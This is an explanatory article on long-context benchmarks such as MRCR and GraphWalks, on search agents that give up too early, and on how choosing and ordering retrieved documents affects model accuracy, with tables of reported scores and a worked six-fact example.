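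MRCR, short for multi-round coreference resolution, tests whether a model can tell near-identical passages apart. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes a long artificial conversation in which the model has to return the answer to one instance of a repeated request. In the version with eight "needles", a user might ask for a poem about penguins eight times, with many other requests in between, and then ask for the sixth poem again. The model has to find the poems, keep track of their order and copy the right one. A model that found all eight but picked one at random would be right one time in eight.

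GraphWalks gives the model a long list of links between codes, such as "a41f leads to 09bc". In the harder version, BFS (breadth-first search), the model starts from one code and lists the codes it reaches after a given number of steps. It has to find every link from the first code, then every link from each code it reaches, and so on. If each code leads to three new ones, a three-step question requires looking up 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 codes, and the correct list has 27 codes. In the easier version, Parents, the model lists only the codes that lead directly to a given one. The F1 score here compares lists of codes instead of words.

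Longer prompts make some of these tasks harder in themselves:

| Test | What stays the same | What grows with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One planted sentence | The sentence and the question | Padding |
| NoLiMa | The sentence and the question | Padding |
| MRCR | The number of matching requests | Other requests, and the gaps between the matching ones |
| GraphWalks | The kind of question | The graph the model has to search |

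The first two come closest to varying length alone, and GraphWalks is furthest from it. Even when the task is fixed, padding can add work. Chroma describes a test called Latent List, in which a model follows a fixed number of operations on a Python list. Padding with extra operations that cancel each other out lowered performance more than padding with print statements, which don't change the list.

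### Scores at up to a million tokens

OpenAI's models improved very quickly on MRCR during 2026. In March, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% with eight needles in prompts of 512,000 to one million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for two later models:

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
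| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by almost 18 points between the two ranges, and GPT-6 Astra's fell by less than four. The comparison uses each model's best scores at any reasoning effort, so a user who chooses a faster setting may get worse results.

In the March comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5% with a million tokens, although both accept prompts that long. GPT-5.2 had scored 98.2% on prompts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but its window ended at 256,000. Tests revealed the weakness beyond that length only when GPT-5.4 extended the window.

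Google uses its own version of MRCR with eight needles. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports a 128,000-token average of 97.0% for the model, up from 91.8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 93.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 81.5%.

Smaller open models do much worse. According to OraCore, the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 scored 66.4% on MRCR at 128,000 tokens, and the 12-billion-parameter version scored 43.4%. Among larger open models, Wizwand's *Long Context on MRCR* listed DeepSeek-V3.2 at 55.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking at 44.2 in January 2026. Wizwand doesn't give the prompt length, and its score for Gemini 3 Pro, 89.7, is more than three times that model's score at a million tokens. MRCR scores are therefore hard to interpret without the prompt length and the number of needles.

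On GraphWalks there is more room to improve. Google DeepMind published these F1 scores for the BFS version, with prompts of 256,000 to one million tokens:

| Model | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 84.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0 |

*Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the model of that name on October 28 as Google's strongest. Carbon scored 12 points higher than Argon, an earlier model of the same generation. GPT-6 Astra almost always finds the right one of eight similar passages, but it got less than three quarters of the possible score when it had to follow links.

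Scores on the two versions of GraphWalks suggest that the steps a question requires are the main difficulty. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that at a million tokens Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on Parents but 79.4 on BFS. Both versions require searching a graph of that size, so length alone can't explain the 18-point gap. BFS questions can also have longer answers, which gives the model more chances to omit a code.

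Scores from different companies are hard to compare, even on a test with the same name. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Yet Google's table gives Fable 5.1 a score of 65.0, well below the 79.4 for the older Mythos 5 at a million tokens, even though Google's range includes shorter prompts. The gap is more likely to come from differences in how the two companies ran the test than from such a large decline in the newer model.

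### How long a prompt a model can really use

A common way to summarise such results is effective context length, the longest prompt at which a model keeps a stated share of its short-prompt accuracy. If $a(L)$ is accuracy at length $L$, $L_0$ is a short prompt and $\theta$ is the share, then the effective length is the largest $L$ up to which

$$a(L) \ge \theta \, a(L_0)$$

In the BFS scores that Agentpedia reports, Mythos 5 fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. If each doubling of the prompt lowers the score by the same number of points, Mythos 5 would fall to 82.0, or 90% of its score at 256,000 tokens, at about 740,000 tokens.

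| Share of the starting score | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 440,000 tokens | 360,000 tokens |
| 90% | 740,000 tokens | 490,000 tokens |
| 85% | Over 1 million | 690,000 tokens |
| 80% | Over 1 million | 950,000 tokens |

Opus 4.8's effective length is more than two and a half times as long with an 80% threshold as with a 95% threshold.

Effective length depends just as much on the starting point. A prompt of 256,000 tokens isn't short, and Mythos 5 would probably score higher on a small graph. If it scored 100 there, it would need a score of 90 to keep 90%, and its effective length would drop from 740,000 tokens to about 290,000. Opus 4.8 would already have fallen short of 90 at 256,000 tokens.

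Because the measure is relative, it can also favor a weak model. A model that falls from 40% to 37% keeps more than 90% of its accuracy, and one that falls from 98% to 85% doesn't, even though the second is still far more useful at the longer length. The result also depends on the test as well as the model. GPT-6 Astra averaged 96.3% on MRCR in the longest range, so it kept at least 95% of its short-prompt score, which can't have been above 100%. Its GraphWalks score gives no reason to expect the same on that test.

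### Searches that end too early

In a planted-fact test, the researcher chooses the prompt's length and knows that it contains the answer. An agent that searches the web builds its prompt as it works, from search results, web pages and its own reasoning, including failed attempts. The prompt may not contain the answer yet, so the agent also has to decide whether to keep searching.

Xia and colleagues studied such searches in June 2026 with four open models: GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. Their windows held about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. The models could search and open pages for up to 100 turns. The questions came from BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch, which use the live web, and BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents. Another model sorted the outcomes by how certain the final reasoning sounded, and agreed with human judges in 98.7% of 300 cases. These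 are the results on 100 BrowseComp questions, each run five times:

| Model | Correct | Confident but wrong | Uncertain and wrong | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 33.8% | 8.0% | 19.6% | 38.6% |
| GLM-5.0 | 44.6% | 10.6% | 26.2% | 18.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 36.0% | 10.6% | 48.2% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.0% | 11.6% | 33.6% | 19.8% |

No search ran out of room or turns. The researchers call the outcomes in the last two columns inconclusive search failures, and these became the most common outcomes as searches grew longer. The pattern was weaker on other benchmarks, and on xbench-DeepSearch all four models gave confident wrong answers more often than they failed inconclusively.

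Hard questions take longer to search, so the worse results of longer searches don't prove that length caused the harm. Xia and colleagues found that inconclusive failures were also common among failed attempts at questions a model usually got right, so at least some searches stopped too soon. Among searches of similar length, these failures were generally more frequent when the model struggled in more of the steps. But the model may have struggled because the question was harder, so difficulty could explain this result too.

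Changing the prompt but keeping the same questions gives better evidence. Telling the models to continue after an inconclusive failure, up to twice per search, barely helped. GLM-4.7's rate of such failures on BrowseComp fell from 58.2% to 57.8%. Removing or condensing old material had a much larger effect.

The researchers tried seven ways of doing this. Three replaced the record with a summary, either at a set length, after ten turns, or when half of the last ten turns showed struggle. Two discarded old tool results, keeping only the last result or those of the last three turns. A sixth kept the last three turns' results and also wrote summaries. In the seventh, the main agent gave tasks to sub-agents, which reported back only a summary. On BrowseComp, they had these effects:

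| Method | Qwen: correct | Qwen: inconclusive failure | Qwen: no answer | GLM-4.7: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 33.8% |
| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 49.0% |
| Summary after ten turns | 46.6% | 1.8% | 38.4% | 44.0% |
| Summary when struggling | 45.8% | 4.6% | 37.0% | 46.8% |
| Keep only the last result | 44.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% | 46.0% |
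| Keep three turns' results | 43.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% | 42.0% |
| Keep three turns' results, with summaries | 48.2% | 16.2% | 17.6% | 44.6% |
| Sub-agents | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 44.0% |

Every method raised accuracy by at least eight points. The fall in inconclusive failures overstates the benefit, though, because many of those searches now ended with no answer. When the researchers let Qwen's record grow to 64,000 tokens before summarising it, instead of 32,000, inconclusive failures rose from 2.4% to 20.2%, but accuracy fell only from 46.6% to 45.0%, which is within the variation between runs. The methods also increased searching. Qwen made about 22 tool calls per question when it kept everything and 57 with sub-agents, so part of the gain comes from the extra searching that shorter prompts allowed.

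Xia and colleagues recommend sub-agents for models that are good at such tasks and simpler methods for weaker models. GLM-5.0's results fit this advice, since it scored 60.0% with sub-agents and 54.2% with the sixth method. But Qwen and GLM-4.7 differed by only 1.2 points on BrowseComp before any of these changes, so something other than general ability may explain why Qwen did best with sub-agents and GLM-4.7 did not.

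Another remedy is to run eight unmodified searches, drop those that end in giving up or an uncertain answer, and take the most common answer among the rest. Qwen scored 62.3% on BrowseComp this way, compared with 52.7% when all eight searches voted. That is higher than its score with sub-agents, but eight searches need roughly 170 tool calls. With equal numbers of calls, the best of the other methods did better on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, though not on xbench-DeepSearch.

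On BrowseComp-Plus, 13.0% of GLM-4.7's searches ended in an uncertain answer that was right, and only 1.8% in an uncertain answer that was wrong. Dropping the uncertain answers still helped, because about 97% of its confident answers were right.

The strongest commercial models now do far better on BrowseComp. OpenAI reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.8% for Claude Opus 5. Xia and colleagues left out such models because the models' reasoning is usually hidden, so it isn't clear whether their remaining failures look similar. The study also doesn't show whether coding agents give up in the same way.

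Developers increasingly manage the record of a model's earlier work as part of the product or the training. OpenAI lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search its earlier context windows in the coding tool Codex, because repeated summaries can lose details such as why a fix failed. Anthropic says Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens and improves its work by using its own notes. *LexiHorizon* (2026), a method for training search agents, keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions but only the recent tool results in full.

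These methods may help less on harder searches. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a database of more than seven million Wikipedia entities to build 544 questions with many plausible candidates at each step. The best model tested answered 34.74% of them, and managing the context added at most 6.8 points.

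## Choosing which facts to include and how to order them

People who build retrieval systems usually don't know which facts a question needs, unlike researchers who plant the facts in a prompt. They have to choose and order documents using only the question and the documents themselves. According to Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, choosing the documents usually matters more than ordering them.

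Five open models answered 237 questions using web pages that often contradict each other. Each model had the same candidate documents throughout, and only the method of choosing which ones went into the prompt changed. In the simplest method, the model rates each document's relevance to the question from 0 to 5, and the highest-rated documents go into the prompt. The table shows how many points this method changed accuracy by, compared with using the first documents in the search results.

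| Documents in the prompt | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +7.6 | +11.4 |
| 5 | −2.1 | +6.8 |
| 10 | +1.3 | +2.1 |

When the prompt had room for ten documents, nearly all the candidates fitted, so the ratings could only change their order and improved accuracy little. Mistral's loss with five documents was only five questions, so it may be due to chance.

Sorting the chosen documents by rating can reduce the accuracy gained from choosing them. On Natural Questions, Mistral scored 32.6% without ratings, 36.2% when the chosen documents stayed in their original search order, and 33.8% when the same documents were sorted from highest to lowest rating.

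One rating per document was enough. Averaging three ratings changed Mistral's accuracy by at most 0.6 points, but for ten documents it takes 31 requests instead of 11, counting the request for the answer.

Most of these questions don't require a chain of facts. Rating each document separately is riskier for those that do, because a document like the one about Tan's film could easily get a low rating.

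### Ordering by relevance

Once the documents are chosen, there are several simple rules for arranging them:

| Rule | What it requires | When it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | A relevance ranking | The model favors the start of the prompt |
| Most relevant last | A relevance ranking | The model favors text near a final question |
| Strongest at both ends | A relevance ranking | Accuracy dips in the middle |
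| Original document order | Passages from one text, and their places in it | Passages depend on earlier ones |
| Time order | Dates | Later events depend on earlier ones |
| Order of the question's steps | A guess at the steps | The answer needs a chain of facts |

In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) tested rules for ordering passages by relevance, using 1,500 single-fact questions and the top five passages from a real search. They also measured each model's accuracy with the needed passage in each of the five positions, then put the highest-ranked passages in the positions where that model was most accurate.

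| Model | Most relevant first | Most relevant last | Top passages in best places | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8% | 68.0% | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5% | 71.3% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 69.6% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.3% | 74.4% | 74.3% | 74.6% |

None of the ordering rules differed significantly from shuffling the passages. The researchers attribute this to the top passages including hard distractors as well as needed passages, since both have more influence in a favored position. With embedding search, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, a hard distractor had a distracting effect of 36% to 44% at the start or end of the list and 28% to 34% in between.

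The case for putting the most relevant documents last is stronger for state-space models, which carry forward a fixed-size memory of the text instead of attending back to it. *Maximally-Informative Retrieval for State Space Model Generation* (2025) tested three small Mamba2 models on four question sets. In all 12 comparisons, this order made the correct answer more probable than the opposite order did.

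### How AttnRank fills the places a model favors

In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) based their ordering method on attention. In all ten models they tested, the question's tokens attended more to documents near the start and end of the list than to those in the middle. This pattern disappeared when the researchers removed punctuation, capital letters and document labels. The models therefore seem to respond to the edges of the document list, not just to the ends of the text.

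A further experiment tested whether attention predicts accuracy, using HotpotQA prompts with two documents needed to answer the question and one irrelevant document. Accuracy was higher in the orders where the needed documents received the most attention. In some cases, it was higher than without the irrelevant document.

Their method, AttnRank, starts by measuring a model's attention to each place in the list. For place $j$, it averages the attention from the question's tokens over $N$ sample prompts:

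$$a_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{attention}_i(j)$$

About 400 samples are enough to measure how much attention the model gives each position, and the measurements can be reused for later questions. Yi and colleagues take them from the model's earliest layer, where attention depends more on position and less on content. For each new question, AttnRank puts the highest-ranked document in the position that gets the most attention, the second-ranked document in the position that gets the second most, and so on.

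For example, suppose a prompt's five positions receive attention of 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25. The best document goes first, the second-best last and the third-best fourth. The documents then appear in the order 1, 4, 5, 3, 2, where 1 is the best.

The table gives average accuracy over the ten models, which had between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters, with five retrieved documents per question.

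| Order | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.57% | 32.75% |
| Most relevant first | 42.63% | 32.85% |
| Most relevant last | 43.55% | 34.50% |
| Strongest at both ends | 42.85% | 32.10% |
| AttnRank | 44.72% | 34.72% |

On HotpotQA, the simple orders differ by less than one point, from 42.57% for random order to 43.55% for putting the most relevant documents last. On 2WikiMultihopQA, they differ by 2.4 points, and putting the most relevant documents at both ends does worse than random order.

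AttnRank beat random order for every model on both question sets, so its gain of about two points is probably real. But it beat the most-relevant-last order by only 1.2 points on HotpotQA and 0.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Two of the ten models did worse on 2WikiMultihopQA with AttnRank than with the most relevant documents last, although the paper describes AttnRank as consistently equal or superior to that order. InternLM3-8B did best on both sets with the most relevant documents first.

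The gains were similar when Yi and colleagues used AttnRank to order worked examples instead of documents. With AttnRank's order, Code Llama correctly tracked what users wanted in a dialogue 47.2% of the time, compared with 45.6% with random order and 46.9% with the most relevant examples last.

AttnRank depends on a good ranking. Yi and colleagues used a retriever designed for multi-hop questions, but an ordinary search might put a distractor in the best place. The method also needs the model's attention weights, which are unavailable for most commercial models. Cuconasu and colleagues' way of finding the best places needs only the model's answers, but it produced no significant gain.

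### Original order, time order and the question's steps

When all the passages come from one long text, restoring their original order can help much more. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, split documents averaging 184,000 tokens into passages of at most 100 tokens and retrieved the best matches for each of 229 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o then read the same passages in one of two orders:

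| Tokens retrieved | Most relevant first | Original order |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 76.2% | 75.6% |
| 5,000 | 82.6% | 85.9% |
| 10,000 | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| 30,000 | 87.8% | 93.1% |
| 40,000 | 86.6% | 91.9% |

A few passages don't read as continuous text in any order, but sorting hundreds of them by relevance produces a shuffled version of the document. The largest gap between the two orders is only about 12 questions. However, original order also did better on a set of 10,391 questions about stories, where GPT-4o-mini's F1 score with 20,000 tokens was 22.1 in original order and 19.2 with the most relevant passages first. Original order doesn't determine how to arrange passages from separate documents.

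Researchers have tested time order less. The closest evidence is in *Knowledge Is Not Static* (Wu, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-4o on how tropical storms would affect American ports. The system retrieves facts from successive forecasts and arranges them in a likely sequence, such as a warning, a port closure and then delays. Shuffling the same facts lowered the overall score from 0.534 to 0.487.

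Some of this drop may come from the format, because the system presents the facts as numbered steps. Shuffled steps could suggest a false sequence, which might be worse than no sequence. Most of the true-or-false scores are also multiples of 1/72, which suggests the researchers used only a small part of the benchmark's 117,178 questions. Still, models also made errors on Chen and colleagues' word problems when the problems described events out of order, and sorting dated facts takes almost no effort.

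The same system predicts the order of steps by learning which facts tend to follow others, partly from their order in the source documents. It scored 0.534 with this learned order, 0.509 with fixed rules and 0.501 without modelling order. These versions could also retrieve different facts, so order may not explain the whole difference.

For a multi-hop question, predicting the steps means working out which fact the model needs first. Code is a clear example because one function often calls another. *Evaluating Long Range Dependency Handling in Code Generation LLMs* reports that many models' performance fell by up to a factor of two when a function referred to one defined later in the prompt. The benefit of ordering facts is less certain for ordinary documents, because Huang and colleagues found little average difference between forward and backward order in models without extra training.

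### Why the rules gain so little

On average, the rules based on relevance gain at most about two points over random order. Yu and colleagues found gaps of 10 points or more by trying every order, but they used the correct answer to pick the best order for each question. The rules have to work without that answer.

Let $s$ be the share of questions that a model gets right in every order, $u$ the share that it gets right in only some orders, and $r$ the chance that a rule picks a good order for one of those. Accuracy is then

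$$A = s + ur$$

Suppose $s$ is 30% and $u$ is 25%, and half of all orders are good for each order-sensitive question. The best orders give 55% accuracy and the worst give 30%, a gap of 25 points. Random order gives 42.5%, and a rule that picks a good order 60% of the time gives 45%, only 2.5 points more than random order.

A relevance ranking gives little information about which order suits a particular question, and it may place a distractor above a needed document. *Rank4Gen* (2026) found large differences between orders even when every document was relevant, so order would still matter with perfect selection.

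### Asking in several orders

If there is no reliable rule for ordering the documents, someone can ask the question with them in several orders and take the most common answer. Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *RoToR*, note that covering every order of $k$ documents takes $k!$ passes through the model. Rotating the list so that each document appears in each position once takes only $k$ passes, and using one order and its reverse takes two.

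| Documents | Every order | Rotations | One order and its reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 10 | 2 |

*Maya a1* (2026) uses rotations for multiple-choice options. Rotations balance the effects of position, but they rarely change which of two neighbouring documents comes first. If the film's document comes directly before the book's in a list of ten, only one of the ten rotations puts the book's first. Using an order and its reverse always puts each document before the other once, but if the two answers differ, a third request is needed to break the tie.

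Voting across different orders of the same facts makes answers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If a model answers a question correctly in 60% of orders, a majority of five random orders is right about 68% of the time. If it answers correctly in 40% of orders, voting lowers this to about 32%. Voting may do better than this when there are many possible answers, because the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers differ.

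Asking several times with the facts in the same order is no substitute for varying the order. When Lee and colleagues took the most common of three answers to the same prompt, Mistral-7B scored 56.1%, the same as with one answer.

Training can move most of the computation to an earlier stage. For Stable-RAG, Zhang and colleagues ran models on all 120 orders of five documents, grouped the orders that produced similar internal states, and generated one answer per group instead of one per order. They then trained the models to prefer right answers to wrong ones, and to reply "I don't know" when the models had failed in every order and the documents didn't contain the answer.

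After Stable-RAG training, a model needs to see the facts in only one order to answer each question. Averaged over three question sets and two search methods, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 45.7% to at least 52.3%, and Qwen3-8B's from 48.1% to at least 50.3%. Ordinary training on correct answers lowered both models' averages. Stable-RAG's gain doesn't come only from handling order better, because its training also teaches models when to answer and which answers are right.

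### Models that give the same answer in every order

Some designs, such as Set-Based Prompting, remove the effect of order altogether. The model processes each document separately and gives them all the same position numbers, so the output is the same whatever order the documents are in. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2024) introduced the method, which works on existing models, and reported only a small loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

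Separate processing is a drawback for multi-hop questions because the model cannot use one document while processing another. It can connect Tan's book with his film only when it processes the question or writes its answer. Yoon and colleagues argue that this separation does more harm as the number of documents grows.

PINE, an earlier method, treats each document in turn as the last in the list, so that the model can process it using information from all the others. It orders the other documents by how much attention they receive, which takes extra computation and can produce ties. Yoon and colleagues' method, RoToR, instead uses one fixed order, such as alphabetical, and rotates it so that each document comes last once.

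Sorting the documents alphabetically before sending them to an ordinary model provides part of this benefit, because the same documents then always produce the same prompt, whatever order the search returned them in. But alphabetical order can still be a bad order, and an ordinary model still processes each document without using information from the ones after it.

Other designs require training. *Set-LLM* (2025) changes the position numbers and the attention rule. It matched or beat ordinary models on multiple-choice questions with randomly ordered options. *Parallel Key-Value Cache Fusion for Position Invariant RAG* (2025) tested a modified Llama 3 on lists of 20 passages. The modified model's accuracy stayed level wherever the needed passage appeared in the list, while ordinary Llama 3's accuracy varied.

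A model that ignores order can still give the same wrong answer every time. It also can't use order when order carries meaning, as in a list of undated events or an answer option such as "none of the above". In such cases, Yoon and colleagues run both the original and order-insensitive models and generally take the more confident answer.

### Trimming and splitting the input

Trimming a prompt helps until it removes information the model needs. *Protocol-Preserving Context Trimming for Agentic Workflows* (2026) found that performance can hold steady as the prompt shrinks, then drop quickly below a certain size. Complex tasks reached this point with less trimming, so an amount that is safe for one task can sharply reduce performance on another. Selecting better what to keep allowed heavier trimming, but performance still dropped past some point.

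Whether trimming helps also depends on the document's original length. In Laitenberger and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o did slightly better with whole documents of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens (91.2%) than with the best passages from them (90.4%). On documents averaging 184,000 tokens, accuracy peaked with 30,000 tokens of passages. Another way to trim is to have the model select and recite the needed facts, then put them in a new prompt.

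Splitting the input also has mixed results. Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* that a weaker model working on separate pieces of a very long input can outperform GPT-4o reading it all at once. But *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) found losses of up to 40 points when models split a task into stages that passed messages to each other. Losses are likely to be largest when each stage can pass on only one message, because any fact left out of that message is lost.

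*The Decomposition Tax* also cites a 2023 comparison on four sets of questions. A model averaged 86.0% with ordinary chain of thought and 85.6% when it broke each question into smaller ones within the same prompt. It averaged 81.8% when it answered each smaller question in a new prompt. Separating the prompts seems to have lowered accuracy much more than breaking up the question did.

Splitting the facts into groups works well for calculating totals, because each group can produce a subtotal. It is harder for multi-hop questions, because the facts needed may end up in different groups. If 20 documents are randomly divided into four groups of five, the chance that two needed documents land in the same group is 4 in 19, or about 21%. If they land in different groups, the prompt containing the film's document must also state that Tan is relevant. Processing the groups one after another can pass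 that information on, but only if the book's document comes before the film's.

More elaborate workflows don't necessarily do better. In Laitenberger and colleagues' test, ReadAgent, which summarises a document page by page and then chooses pages to reread, scored 90.3% using an average of 86,000 tokens per question. A single prompt with 30,000 tokens of passages in their original order scored 93.1%.

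### A prompt of six facts

Suppose a search returns six facts for the question "Which award did a film by the author of the picture book *The Red Tree* win?" The table gives invented relevance ratings from 0 to 5, first for the original question and then for a follow-up, "Which award did a film by Shaun Tan win?"

| Fact | Original question | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| A. Shaun Tan wrote and illustrated the picture book *The Red Tree*. | 5 | 2 |
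| B. Caitlín R. Kiernan wrote a novel called *The Red Tree*. | 3 | 0 |
| C. Kiernan has won the Bram Stoker Award twice. | 2 | 1 |
| D. *The Lost Thing*, a film by Andrew Ruhemann and Shaun Tan, won an Academy Award for Best Animated Short Film in 2011. | 2 | 5 |
| E. *The Arrival* is another book by Shaun Tan. | 1 | 1 |
| F. Soil acidity affects which nutrients plants can absorb. | 0 | 0 |

It is safer to use fact A to identify Tan and then rate the facts again for the follow-up question. The best fact from each round is needed, so the prompt keeps A and D. Choosing the two facts with the highest original ratings would keep A and B but omit the film's award.

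A second round is worth running if the budget allows it, because B and C form a complete chain of facts leading to a wrong answer, like those that misled models in Bhuiya and colleagues' tests. Otherwise, keeping A, B, C and D is better than keeping only A and B, because a missing fact usually does more harm than a few distractors.

Under the original ratings, the most-relevant-last rule would put D before A, because A resembles the question more. The fact about the film would then come before the fact that its co-creator wrote *The Red Tree*. Following the question's steps puts A first. The evidence for this order is weaker than the evidence for removing B and C, because forward order helps only slightly on average and some models do better with backward order on certain questions.

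The question goes last, because Ok and Lee found large losses when it came only before the text. The finished prompt is:

> Shaun Tan wrote and illustrated the picture book *The Red Tree*. *The Lost Thing*, a film by Andrew Ruhemann and Shaun Tan, won the Academy Award for Best Animated Short Film in 2011. Which award did a film by the author of *The Red Tree* win?

**Checking.** Two facts have only two possible orders, so one more request with D first covers both. Repeating the two facts in a single prompt also presents both orders, and adds only about 50 tokens because the facts are short. If the two requests give different answers, the model can reason in writing, starting with the name of the book's author.
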